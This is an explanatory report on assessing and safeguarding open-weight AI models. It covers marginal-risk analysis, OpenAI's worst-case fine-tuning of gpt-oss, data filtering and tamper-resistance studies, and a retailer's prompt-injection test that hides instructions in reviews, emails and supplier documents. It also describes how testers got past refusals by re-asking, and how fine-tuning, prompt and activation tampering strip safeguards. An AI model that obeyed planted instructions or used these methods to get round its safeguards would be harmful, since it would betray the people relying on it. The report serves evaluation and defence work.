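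Engineers build a private copy of the assistant with invented customers and orders. They write 20 instructions and hide each one in a product review, a customer's email and a supplier's document, testing it ten times in each place. Of the 600 attempts, 18 succeed, a 3% rate that a manager might mistake for a pass.

But all 18 successes come from two of the 20 wordings, each of which worked in 9 of its 30 attempts. An attacker would use one of those two and ignore the rest. At a 30% success rate, planting the instruction in five reviews that the assistant reads separately gives an 83% chance that at least one works, so the model fails the assessment. Results like these are why CAISI advises testers to repeat their attacks and to look at individual tasks as well as the average.

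The retailer runs the same test on its current hosted model, and the most effective wording succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts. That is better but still over the limit. Neither model should be able to pay out money after reading a stranger's text, so choosing the hosted model instead wouldn't solve the problem.

The retailer therefore approves the open model only for questions about deliveries and returns. Refund requests go to the short program that compares the purchase date with the return window, and staff handle whatever the program can't. The engineers repeat all 600 attempts on the restricted version and confirm that no payment goes through, even when the model tries to make one. They also test it with long conversations, since Cisco's results suggest that single prompts would miss most jailbreaks. The retailer keeps the hosted model under contract for three months as a fallback.

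The approval covers one exact file, identified by its hash, in one application. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on audit planning call for extra assessments after significant changes such as new models, new rules or security incidents. The retailer makes that more specific and reopens the decision if:

- it wants to change the weights, the template or the level of compression
- it wants to give the assistant a new tool or a new source of text written by strangers
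- someone reports a serious flaw in the model or in the model it came from
- the monitoring shows a change in behaviour that the engineers can't explain
- the developer stops publishing fixes, or a new law or contract rules the model out

If none of these happens within 12 months, the retailer repeats the assessment, because attackers will have had a year to find wordings its engineers never thought of.

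## Assessing the risk of releasing a model's weights

The furniture retailer assesses an open model to protect itself and its customers, but the developer also has to consider everyone a stranger might harm with the model. Before publishing the weights, the developer needs to estimate how much more danger releasing them would create than withholding them.

### Marginal risk

That difference is the marginal risk of the release:

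Marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Suppose one point of risk stands for ten serious break-ins a year. If analysts expect 50 points of risk from AI-assisted break-ins without the release and 53 with it, the marginal risk of the release is 3 points, or 30 break-ins a year.

An alarming demonstration isn't enough to establish marginal risk. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher who asked an open Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and got an answer. But the answer may have been wrong, or no more useful than a textbook. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) cites two studies which found that language models didn't give significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. Those studies are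 too old to settle the question for current models, but a developer needs a comparison like theirs.

The risk without the release is a forecast, so it can differ from today's risk. If a competitor is certain to publish an equally capable model in five months, the release only brings the danger forward, adding about 12 break-ins in total instead of 30 every year. However, the competitor may be reasoning the same way about this developer, and neither model would come out if both waited.

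The result also depends on whether the developer compares publishing the weights with offering the same model as a hosted service, with the open models already available, or with ordinary tools such as search engines. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted service would be safe, since people also get past the safeguards on hosted models.

### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

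Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps, based on how security engineers analyse threats. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a model to find flaws in software.

| Step | Their answer in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws to attack |
| Existing risk, without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to find them all |
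| Existing defences | Several layers of protection, defenders' own scans, and bug bounties |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model; providers of hosted models also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep their access to the best tools and use them, and better models don't greatly favour attackers |

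They concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable in early 2024, but the evidence has changed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the update. GLM-5.3 produced attacks for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

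Researchers ran that test, so it doesn't show that criminals have done the same. Skilled attackers could already work backwards from a fix before GLM-5.3 existed, so the marginal risk comes from people who lacked the skill or time, and from people whom a hosted service would have blocked. Quantifying that risk would require estimating how many of these people there are and how often they would succeed before the update arrived.

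Defences have changed too. Browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would reduce the danger whichever model an attacker used. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This could be a large benefit, depending on how many of the flaws were serious and how many the maintainers have fixed.

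The same six steps can lead to the opposite conclusion for another kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models could produce pictures of a specific person, many ran on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they couldn't show that open models had increased the risk.

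### NTIA's 2024 report and what followed

In 2023, an executive order from President Biden required the US government to study models with widely available weights. NTIA based the resulting report on marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when a powerful model's weights are public than when they aren't.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from less powerful models.
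- The risk comes from future releases, beyond what people can do with weights that are already public.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. It also acknowledged a serious problem with its method, which is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release. According to Longterm Wiki's *NTIA report on open-weight AI models*, NTIA recommended no immediate restrictions and said the government should collect data and weigh the risks and benefits before deciding whether to act.

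President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). By August 2026 his administration had voluntary safety reviews for powerful models, but according to MacCarthy they apparently leave out open-weight ones. Policymakers in Washington also debated banning open weights that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The United States therefore has less formal oversight of open-weight releases than NTIA proposed, although the models are now far more capable.

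### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that, before the release, the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability, OpenAI's own danger threshold, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and only this second question is about marginal risk.

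In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests, which is little help in judging the risk of a model that strangers can retrain. The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They trained others for maximum capability in biology or cybersecurity, and released none of them.

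The biology tests covered failed experiments, mistakes in laboratory procedures, and practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. They also included written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. For one new test, PhD scientists supplied 52 procedures that they had used and that weren't available online. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run four more tests.

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system to find hidden text. The model also had to attack five simulated networks, which required a longer series of steps.

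| Compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3, a hosted OpenAI model below the "High" threshold | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest; about equal on SecureBio's | Equal or worse on every test |
| Other open models | Generally the best, often by a small margin | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding mistakes in procedures | No comparison |

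On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. But when Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss as released and without browsing, another open model already matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could tolerate that many failures, but someone attacking a live system would probably set off an alarm. Most of the model's failures had ordinary causes, such as poor time management or abandoning a promising approach.

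OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached "High" capability in either area, and the company released the model. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The 2026 conference version of the study, also by Wallace and colleagues, describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

A developer is well placed to run such a test because it knows the model and has better training tools than most attackers. If its own specialists can't make the model dangerous, that is much stronger evidence of safety than a high refusal rate. But the test can't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had little specialist training data and used fairly simple tools, and attackers can apply methods invented later to the same weights.

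Their comparisons contain errors in both directions. They didn't fine-tune the other open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was. But for the biology comparison with o3, they used a version that didn't refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. A real attacker would have to get past o3's safeguards and might lose the account, so the comparison understates how much gpt-oss adds to what attackers could already do.

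OpenAI also chose the threshold and most of the tests for a model it wanted to publish. SecureBio's involvement helps, but outsiders couldn't run their own fine-tuning tests until the weights were public. Most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones, so they couldn't measure how many novices would succeed in a real laboratory.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Both open and closed models have improved greatly since that study. In late 2026, the best open models are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, although the gap depends on the test:

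- On general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.
- Hugging Face's autumn report gives a lag of two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article.
- On cybersecurity, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
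- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open model in that field.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models?*, a May 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models perform on unfamiliar work.

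A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in capability when models improve quickly. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed models by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. If that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. A company with access to the best closed models can look for its own weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. UK AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, was significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the newest closed models.

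A weaker open model can still add risk, because it may be cheaper and nobody can cut off its users. UK AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused shorter tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

### From low marginal risk to a decision to publish

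Developers who find a low marginal risk often treat it as a reason to publish. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A developer should consider only the danger that its own release adds.
2. A release adds little danger if people can already do the same things with existing models and tools.
3. Tests show that people can already do what this model does.
4. The benefits of the release are greater than the small danger it adds.
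5. The developer should therefore publish the weights.

Considering only the added danger makes sense for one release, but the results can be bad when every developer does it. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten releases add 3 points each to the 50 points in the earlier example:

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
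|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Fifth | 62 | 65 | 3 | 15 |
| Tenth | 77 | 80 | 3 | 30 |

Each of the ten developers can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but together they have added 300 break-ins a year. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, gives the same warning and recommendation. NTIA similarly said that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

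Two replies are fair but don't make the argument sound. The first is that defences improve too. If each release adds 3 points of risk and better security then removes 2, ten releases raise the total by only 10. This reply requires evidence that defences are keeping up. The second is that a single developer can't do much about the total, since the tenth developer prevents only 3 of the 30 points by holding back. That is a reason for developers to agree on a shared limit. If they set it at 15 points above the original baseline, the sixth release would have to wait until defences improved.

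Whether existing models make a new one harmless depends on who can use them and how. An attacker using a hosted model can lose access mid-attack, while one with an open model can keep trying until the budget runs out. Two models with equal test scores may therefore add very different amounts of danger. This difference is usually smaller between two open models, so comparing gpt-oss with R1 and Kimi K2 was more informative than comparing it with o3.

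Test results are also uncertain, and a developer can't reverse a release. Suppose a release would bring $15 million in benefits, with a 90% chance of doing $1 million of harm and a 10% chance of doing $100 million. The expected harm is $10.9 million, so releasing now is worth $4.1 million on average.

Now suppose the developer could spend three months finding out whether the model is dangerous, at a cost of $2 million in delayed benefits. It would release the safer model, for a gain of $12 million, and withhold the dangerous one, so waiting would be worth $10.8 million on average. Even if the tests detected a dangerous model only half the time, waiting would be worth $6.45 million. Delay is useful only if the developer learns something from it. The developer of a hosted model has less reason to wait, because it can withdraw the model at the first sign of harm.

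Developers also have to measure benefits the same way as risks. If a new model adds little danger because similar models are available, it may add little benefit for the same reason. A researcher who already has Kimi K3 gains less from a second, equally capable model than from the first. If the new model is cheaper, smaller or better at a neglected language, the developer should count only those improvements as benefits.

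The choice between open and hosted release matters more for research. According to CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, researchers with closed models almost only prompted them, while most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal workings needed the weights. Research on a model's internals is therefore usually an added benefit of open release, but prompting is not, because hosted models also allow it. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research also requires the training data.

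The six steps are not meant to be a complete way to decide whether to release a model's weights. They don't include a method for weighing benefits against risks, and they can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. A low marginal risk is a good reason to consider publishing the weights, but it doesn't justify the decision without evidence about the total risk and the benefits.

### Testing in proportion to the risk

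In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices, which developers designed largely for closed models, miss the distinct risks of open ones. They propose four criteria, labelled PE1 to PE4. Of the 37 families of open models they reviewed, released between 2025 and April 2026, only one met all four criteria and most met none.

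This finding is about testing, so a model family that met none of the criteria could still be harmless. But developers can't know a model's marginal risk if they haven't tested how strangers might change it.

Testing every model as thoroughly as gpt-oss would be wasteful. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what a test can reveal against the burden it imposes. Testers can begin with a test that takes little effort, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model does badly enough, they may be able to rule out a serious risk without further testing.

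There are too many models to test each one thoroughly. Hugging Face hosts more than three million, including over 170,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen models alone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that tests involving fine-tuning are especially hard to run at this scale because they require so much computing. At an assumed $10,000 per test, covering the Qwen derivatives would cost $1.7 billion. If a furniture retailer published a version of Qwen that it had trained to answer questions about sofas, a few cheap checks and a search for customers' personal data in its answers would probably be enough.

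Tse and colleagues base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. This is practical, but if the best closed models are very dangerous, a model well below them may be dangerous too. Developers should also test against a fixed level of harm, as OpenAI did with its "High" threshold.

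### Tiered release

Supporters of tiered release want developers to grant more access to a model as they gather more evidence that it is safe, rather than simply choose between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open, each with its own risks and benefits.

Özcan and colleagues propose keeping most models open but letting only approved researchers download the most dangerous ones. They compare this with medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which gives trusted users access under security rules. Other researchers could work with a model in a protected environment without receiving the weights. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar proposal, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems.

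Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases the model in stages, limits it to approved users, or offers it as a hosted service while assessing the weights |
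| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance for a particular danger | Suspends the release |

A developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after fine-tuning, and how well society could cope with the harm. Tse and colleagues conclude that a capability acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one. Even if most people can't fine-tune a large model, one professional team can remove its safeguards and share the altered copy with everyone else.

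They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer that wanted to publish the weights would have an incentive to choose green. An outside reviewer would help, especially for models near the boundary.

Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese company had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Tse and colleagues cite the release as an example of good practice, though some of them work for Z.ai.

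A two-week delay is enough to warn software makers about some serious flaws, but companies can take months to fix them. The delay also ended in full publication, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A staged release is most useful if the developer is willing to stop when the early results are bad.

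Limiting downloads has a different weakness, because an approved user can leak the file. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which became widely available in March 2023 despite restrictions on who could use it. If 300 laboratories have the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 95%. Protected environments avoid much of this risk, but they give researchers less freedom and cost money to maintain.

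### The case for wide openness

Supporters of wide openness argue that it spreads power and makes AI safer. NVIDIA's July open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), was signed by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. The signatories say that open weights let businesses, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without building a model themselves or depending on one supplier, and that the resulting competition lowers prices and keeps the gains from going to a few companies.

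Mozilla emphasises people whom commercial developers neglect. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These users couldn't have got what they needed from a commercial service, and nobody can take their models away. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues more moderately that open and closed models have complementary roles and a country needs both.

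The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Its signatories accept that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they point out that closed models can also fail or be obtained by people who would misuse them, and that outsiders can't inspect them. If most of society relies on a few closed models, a fault in one could affect everybody.

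Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they benefit commercially from openness. Developers of closed models have the opposite interest. OpenAI has both interests. Its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with advanced hacking skills less than a month after the company signed the letter.

In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the OpenAI models that attacked it in the summer. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that criminals can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. They could both be right, because Hugging Face has far more security expertise than a typical hospital. Defenders will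 therefore benefit most where someone can quickly fix the problems a model finds.

The case for releasing a model's weights is strongest when the model is useful but adds little to what attackers can do, which is probably true of most models on Hugging Face. The case is much weaker when a model makes a new kind of serious attack possible. The benefits of competition and local control don't require releasing every such model immediately, especially if a slightly weaker one is already available.

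MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants the US government to review both open and closed models before release and ban those that fail. Reviewers can test a model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did, which addresses the common objection that a review is pointless because anyone can remove them. To the objection that a ban wouldn't stop copies from spreading abroad, MacCarthy replies that it could still apply to download sites and cloud companies, and proposes cooperation with China on the rest. NTIA's report suggests that a ban would work better for large models, which usually need commercial data centres, than for small ones that people can run at home.

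## Safeguards and fixes once weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls it would have over a hosted model. The UK AI Security Institute lists four abilities that are "lost permanently": disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. OpenAI could roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it couldn't have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

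### What still works after release

| Control | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Anyone who runs a copy can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can't see or stop private use |
| Labels that mark text or images as AI-made | Users can run the model without them |
| Refusals learned in training | They stay in the file, but users can undo them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | They last until somebody fills them |
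| Licence terms | They restrain people who obey them or whom the developer can sue |
| Hosting platforms' rules | They affect public copies on that platform |
| A better version | It helps whoever installs it |

Filters are still worth publishing with a model. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA offer separate models that screen prompts and answers, and a furniture retailer could put one in front of its assistant on the first day. The filter would protect the retailer from customers' mistakes and casual attackers, but it wouldn't stop someone who downloads the model to misuse it.

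Licences have a similar weakness, and Tse and colleagues note that a model's use restrictions also don't reliably carry over when someone uploads a modified copy.

Hosting platforms have more practical power because they can delete a file or require users to register before downloading it. Hugging Face bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Even so, in July it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as lacking safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In October it removed one explicitly meant for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up.

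The policy is hard to apply because a model that never refuses isn't necessarily designed for crime. Determined criminals could also remove the safeguards themselves, but taking down the ready-made copies probably hinders people who lack the skill.

### Measuring tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when users can change the model. Researchers usually measure it by how much effort it takes to restore an ability the developer removed or suppressed. They may count that effort in tokens of training text, computing time, or training steps (single adjustments of the weights, each made after a batch of examples).

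A model's measured tamper resistance depends on how much of the dangerous ability has to return. Suppose an unprotected model answers 60% of the questions on a dangerous subject and the protected one answers 30%. If the protected model needs 5,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach 60%, a researcher might report a tamper resistance of 5,000 steps. But if it reaches 50% after only 400 steps, that may be enough for an attacker. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) addresses this by testing the model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. It also checks the model's general abilities, since an attacker gains little from a model that has recovered dangerous knowledge but can no longer write coherently.

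### Filtering the training data

The most durable safeguard so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint project of EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from all the text, and others from versions without documents related to biological threats.

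A program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. In the main stage of training, the team removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage, a strict version of the filter applied the same rule and removed 9.36%. A milder version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which removed 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

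The team tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test that uses questions about fairly harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the team scored each possible answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them.

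The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards, which developers had added after training. The filtered models also still lacked knowledge of that subject after they were fine-tuned on unrelated text, as an ordinary business might do.

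O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This is encouraging, but the models were small and weaker than other open models of their size. The filter also removed about one document in twelve, which the team acknowledges could have effects that standard tests miss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good data. Filtering individual tokens can keep some of it.

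Even after a tenfold improvement, attacks can be inexpensive. Each of the longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think suitable training text may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The need for such material would hinder a lone amateur much more than a government laboratory that already has it.

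### What filtering doesn't prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers, and filtered models answered them well after reading each paper's abstract. A person who already has the right document may not need much help from a model, which limits the danger. But a model might also find and combine documents that the person wouldn't have found, and *Open Technical Problems* notes that nobody has directly tested how much worse a model is at this when it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

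Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to tamper with. Their plausible hypothesis is that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request.

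Cybersecurity is a harder case for filtering training data because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that had never read about software flaws couldn't help anyone attack a browser or help the browser's maker defend it. Results also depend on how a developer filters. Filtering was ineffective when Wallace and colleagues tried it for gpt-oss.

An attacker who has the data removed from pretraining can also add it back through fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models trained without the proteins of certain viruses. Fine-tuning on those proteins restored almost all the lost performance, although larger models needed more compute. Biological data of this kind is often public, so collecting it would be less of an obstacle.

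### Safeguards added after training

Developers can also train a finished model to refuse requests or "unlearn" a subject. This costs much less than training a new model, but the safeguards are easier to undo. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimates that the best methods withstand a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Casper co-led the filtering study, but *TamperBench* (2026) also supports the general point. It covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering, and reports that current defences of this type largely fail.

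The TAR method shows why outside tests are important. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that attackers couldn't remove TAR's protection even after hundreds of steps. O'Brien and colleagues cite two later studies in which TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because it takes a lot of compute to run, so their tenfold figure doesn't reflect a direct comparison with TAR.

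Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. In tests without tampering, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. It also stopped models from using dangerous information in a document they had just read, which filtering couldn't do. But fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid it. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but none withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the relevant documents.

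Safeguards can also fail by accident. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If the retailer fine-tuned its assistant on 5,000 questions about sofas, the assistant might become worse at refusing abusive requests even as it got better at describing fabrics.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a second safeguard. They trained models on filtered text, pausing regularly to make them worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

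| Safeguard, in a model with about a billion weights | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

Suppression multiplied the required fine-tuning by about 20 in this model, but only by 3 in one with 113 million weights. If the effect keeps growing with model size, the method could be very useful for large models, but nobody has shown that it does. Suppression reduced general ability only a little, and ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, somewhat more.

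Two million tokens is still only about 0.01 per cent of the model's training text. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering also disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Document filtering alone lasted only 100,000 tokens here, compared with 305 million in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and tests, so neither figure measures the strength of filtering in general.

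### Tampering without training

All these figures are for attackers who fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that testing only fine-tuning is too narrow. People who run their own copy can also manipulate its prompts or its internal activity, which takes far fewer resources and leaves the weights unchanged.

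The paper covers three models. Qwen3.5-9B is a general open-weight model, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct had safety measures built into its early training, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning remained brittle, and the rate of harmful responses rose substantially.

This makes sense for the self-destructive safeguard, which does nothing unless someone fine-tunes the model. The results are less of a problem for data filtering, because a model that has lost its refusals may still get a dangerous procedure wrong if it never learned the facts. A rise in harmful responses therefore doesn't show by itself how much help an attacker would get, so testers should measure both how often the model complies and whether its answers are correct.

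The paper recommends testing at three levels before release: prompts, internal activity and weights. This is a sensible minimum, and the first two levels should add little work because they require no training. A developer that reports only resistance to fine-tuning may not have tested the attacks that take the least effort.

### Sixteen open problems

*Open Technical Problems*, published in March 2026, sets out 16 unsolved problems across the life of an open-weight model.

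| Stage | Problems | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Which kinds of harm can filtering prevent? |
| Training for tamper resistance | 3 | Can a model resist using harmful information that it looks up? |
| Testing under tampering | 4 | How can anyone test thousands of models? |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Can a developer keep part of a model private without making it too slow? |
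| Tracing models | 3 | Can a watermark survive ordinary changes to a model? |

The paper also surveys the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentions choosing training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation reports tests under tampering, and none of the ten families' documentation mentions tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace copies. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but adopters can't rely on undocumented work.

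### Tracing modified copies

When someone finds a flaw in a model, its developer needs to know which other models inherited the flaw. A model's page may name the model it was built from, but uploaders can leave this out or get it wrong. *Open Technical Problems* describes three technical ways to trace a model's origin, none of which is ready for general use.

Watermarking puts a hidden mark in a model's weights or behaviour. Compressing the model, fine-tuning it or merging it with another can make current marks undetectable. Heritage inference uses statistical signs to test whether two models share an ancestor. It works best when a model has one parent, and is less reliable for merged models and models trained on another model's answers. Proof of training would give each model a cryptographic record of how its developer made it, but producing one for a model with billions of weights currently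 takes far too much computing.

Heritage inference is also hard to scale. If each comparison took one second, finding every descendant of one flawed model among the three million on Hugging Face would take 35 days on one machine or about 50 minutes on a thousand, which is manageable in an emergency. Mapping every relationship on the site would take 4.5 trillion comparisons.

Even a low error rate would produce many false matches. If the model had 2,000 real descendants and the test wrongly matched one unrelated model in a thousand, the site would get about 3,000 false matches. It could reasonably warn the owners of all 5,000 matched models, but it shouldn't delete the models on that evidence. The search would also miss every copy on a private machine.

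### A serious flaw after release

Suppose a developer publishes a model in January, and 10,000 organisations run it, including the retailer. In June, a researcher finds that a certain document layout makes the model treat the document's text as instructions from its operator. The retailer's assistant reads suppliers' documents, so it is exposed.

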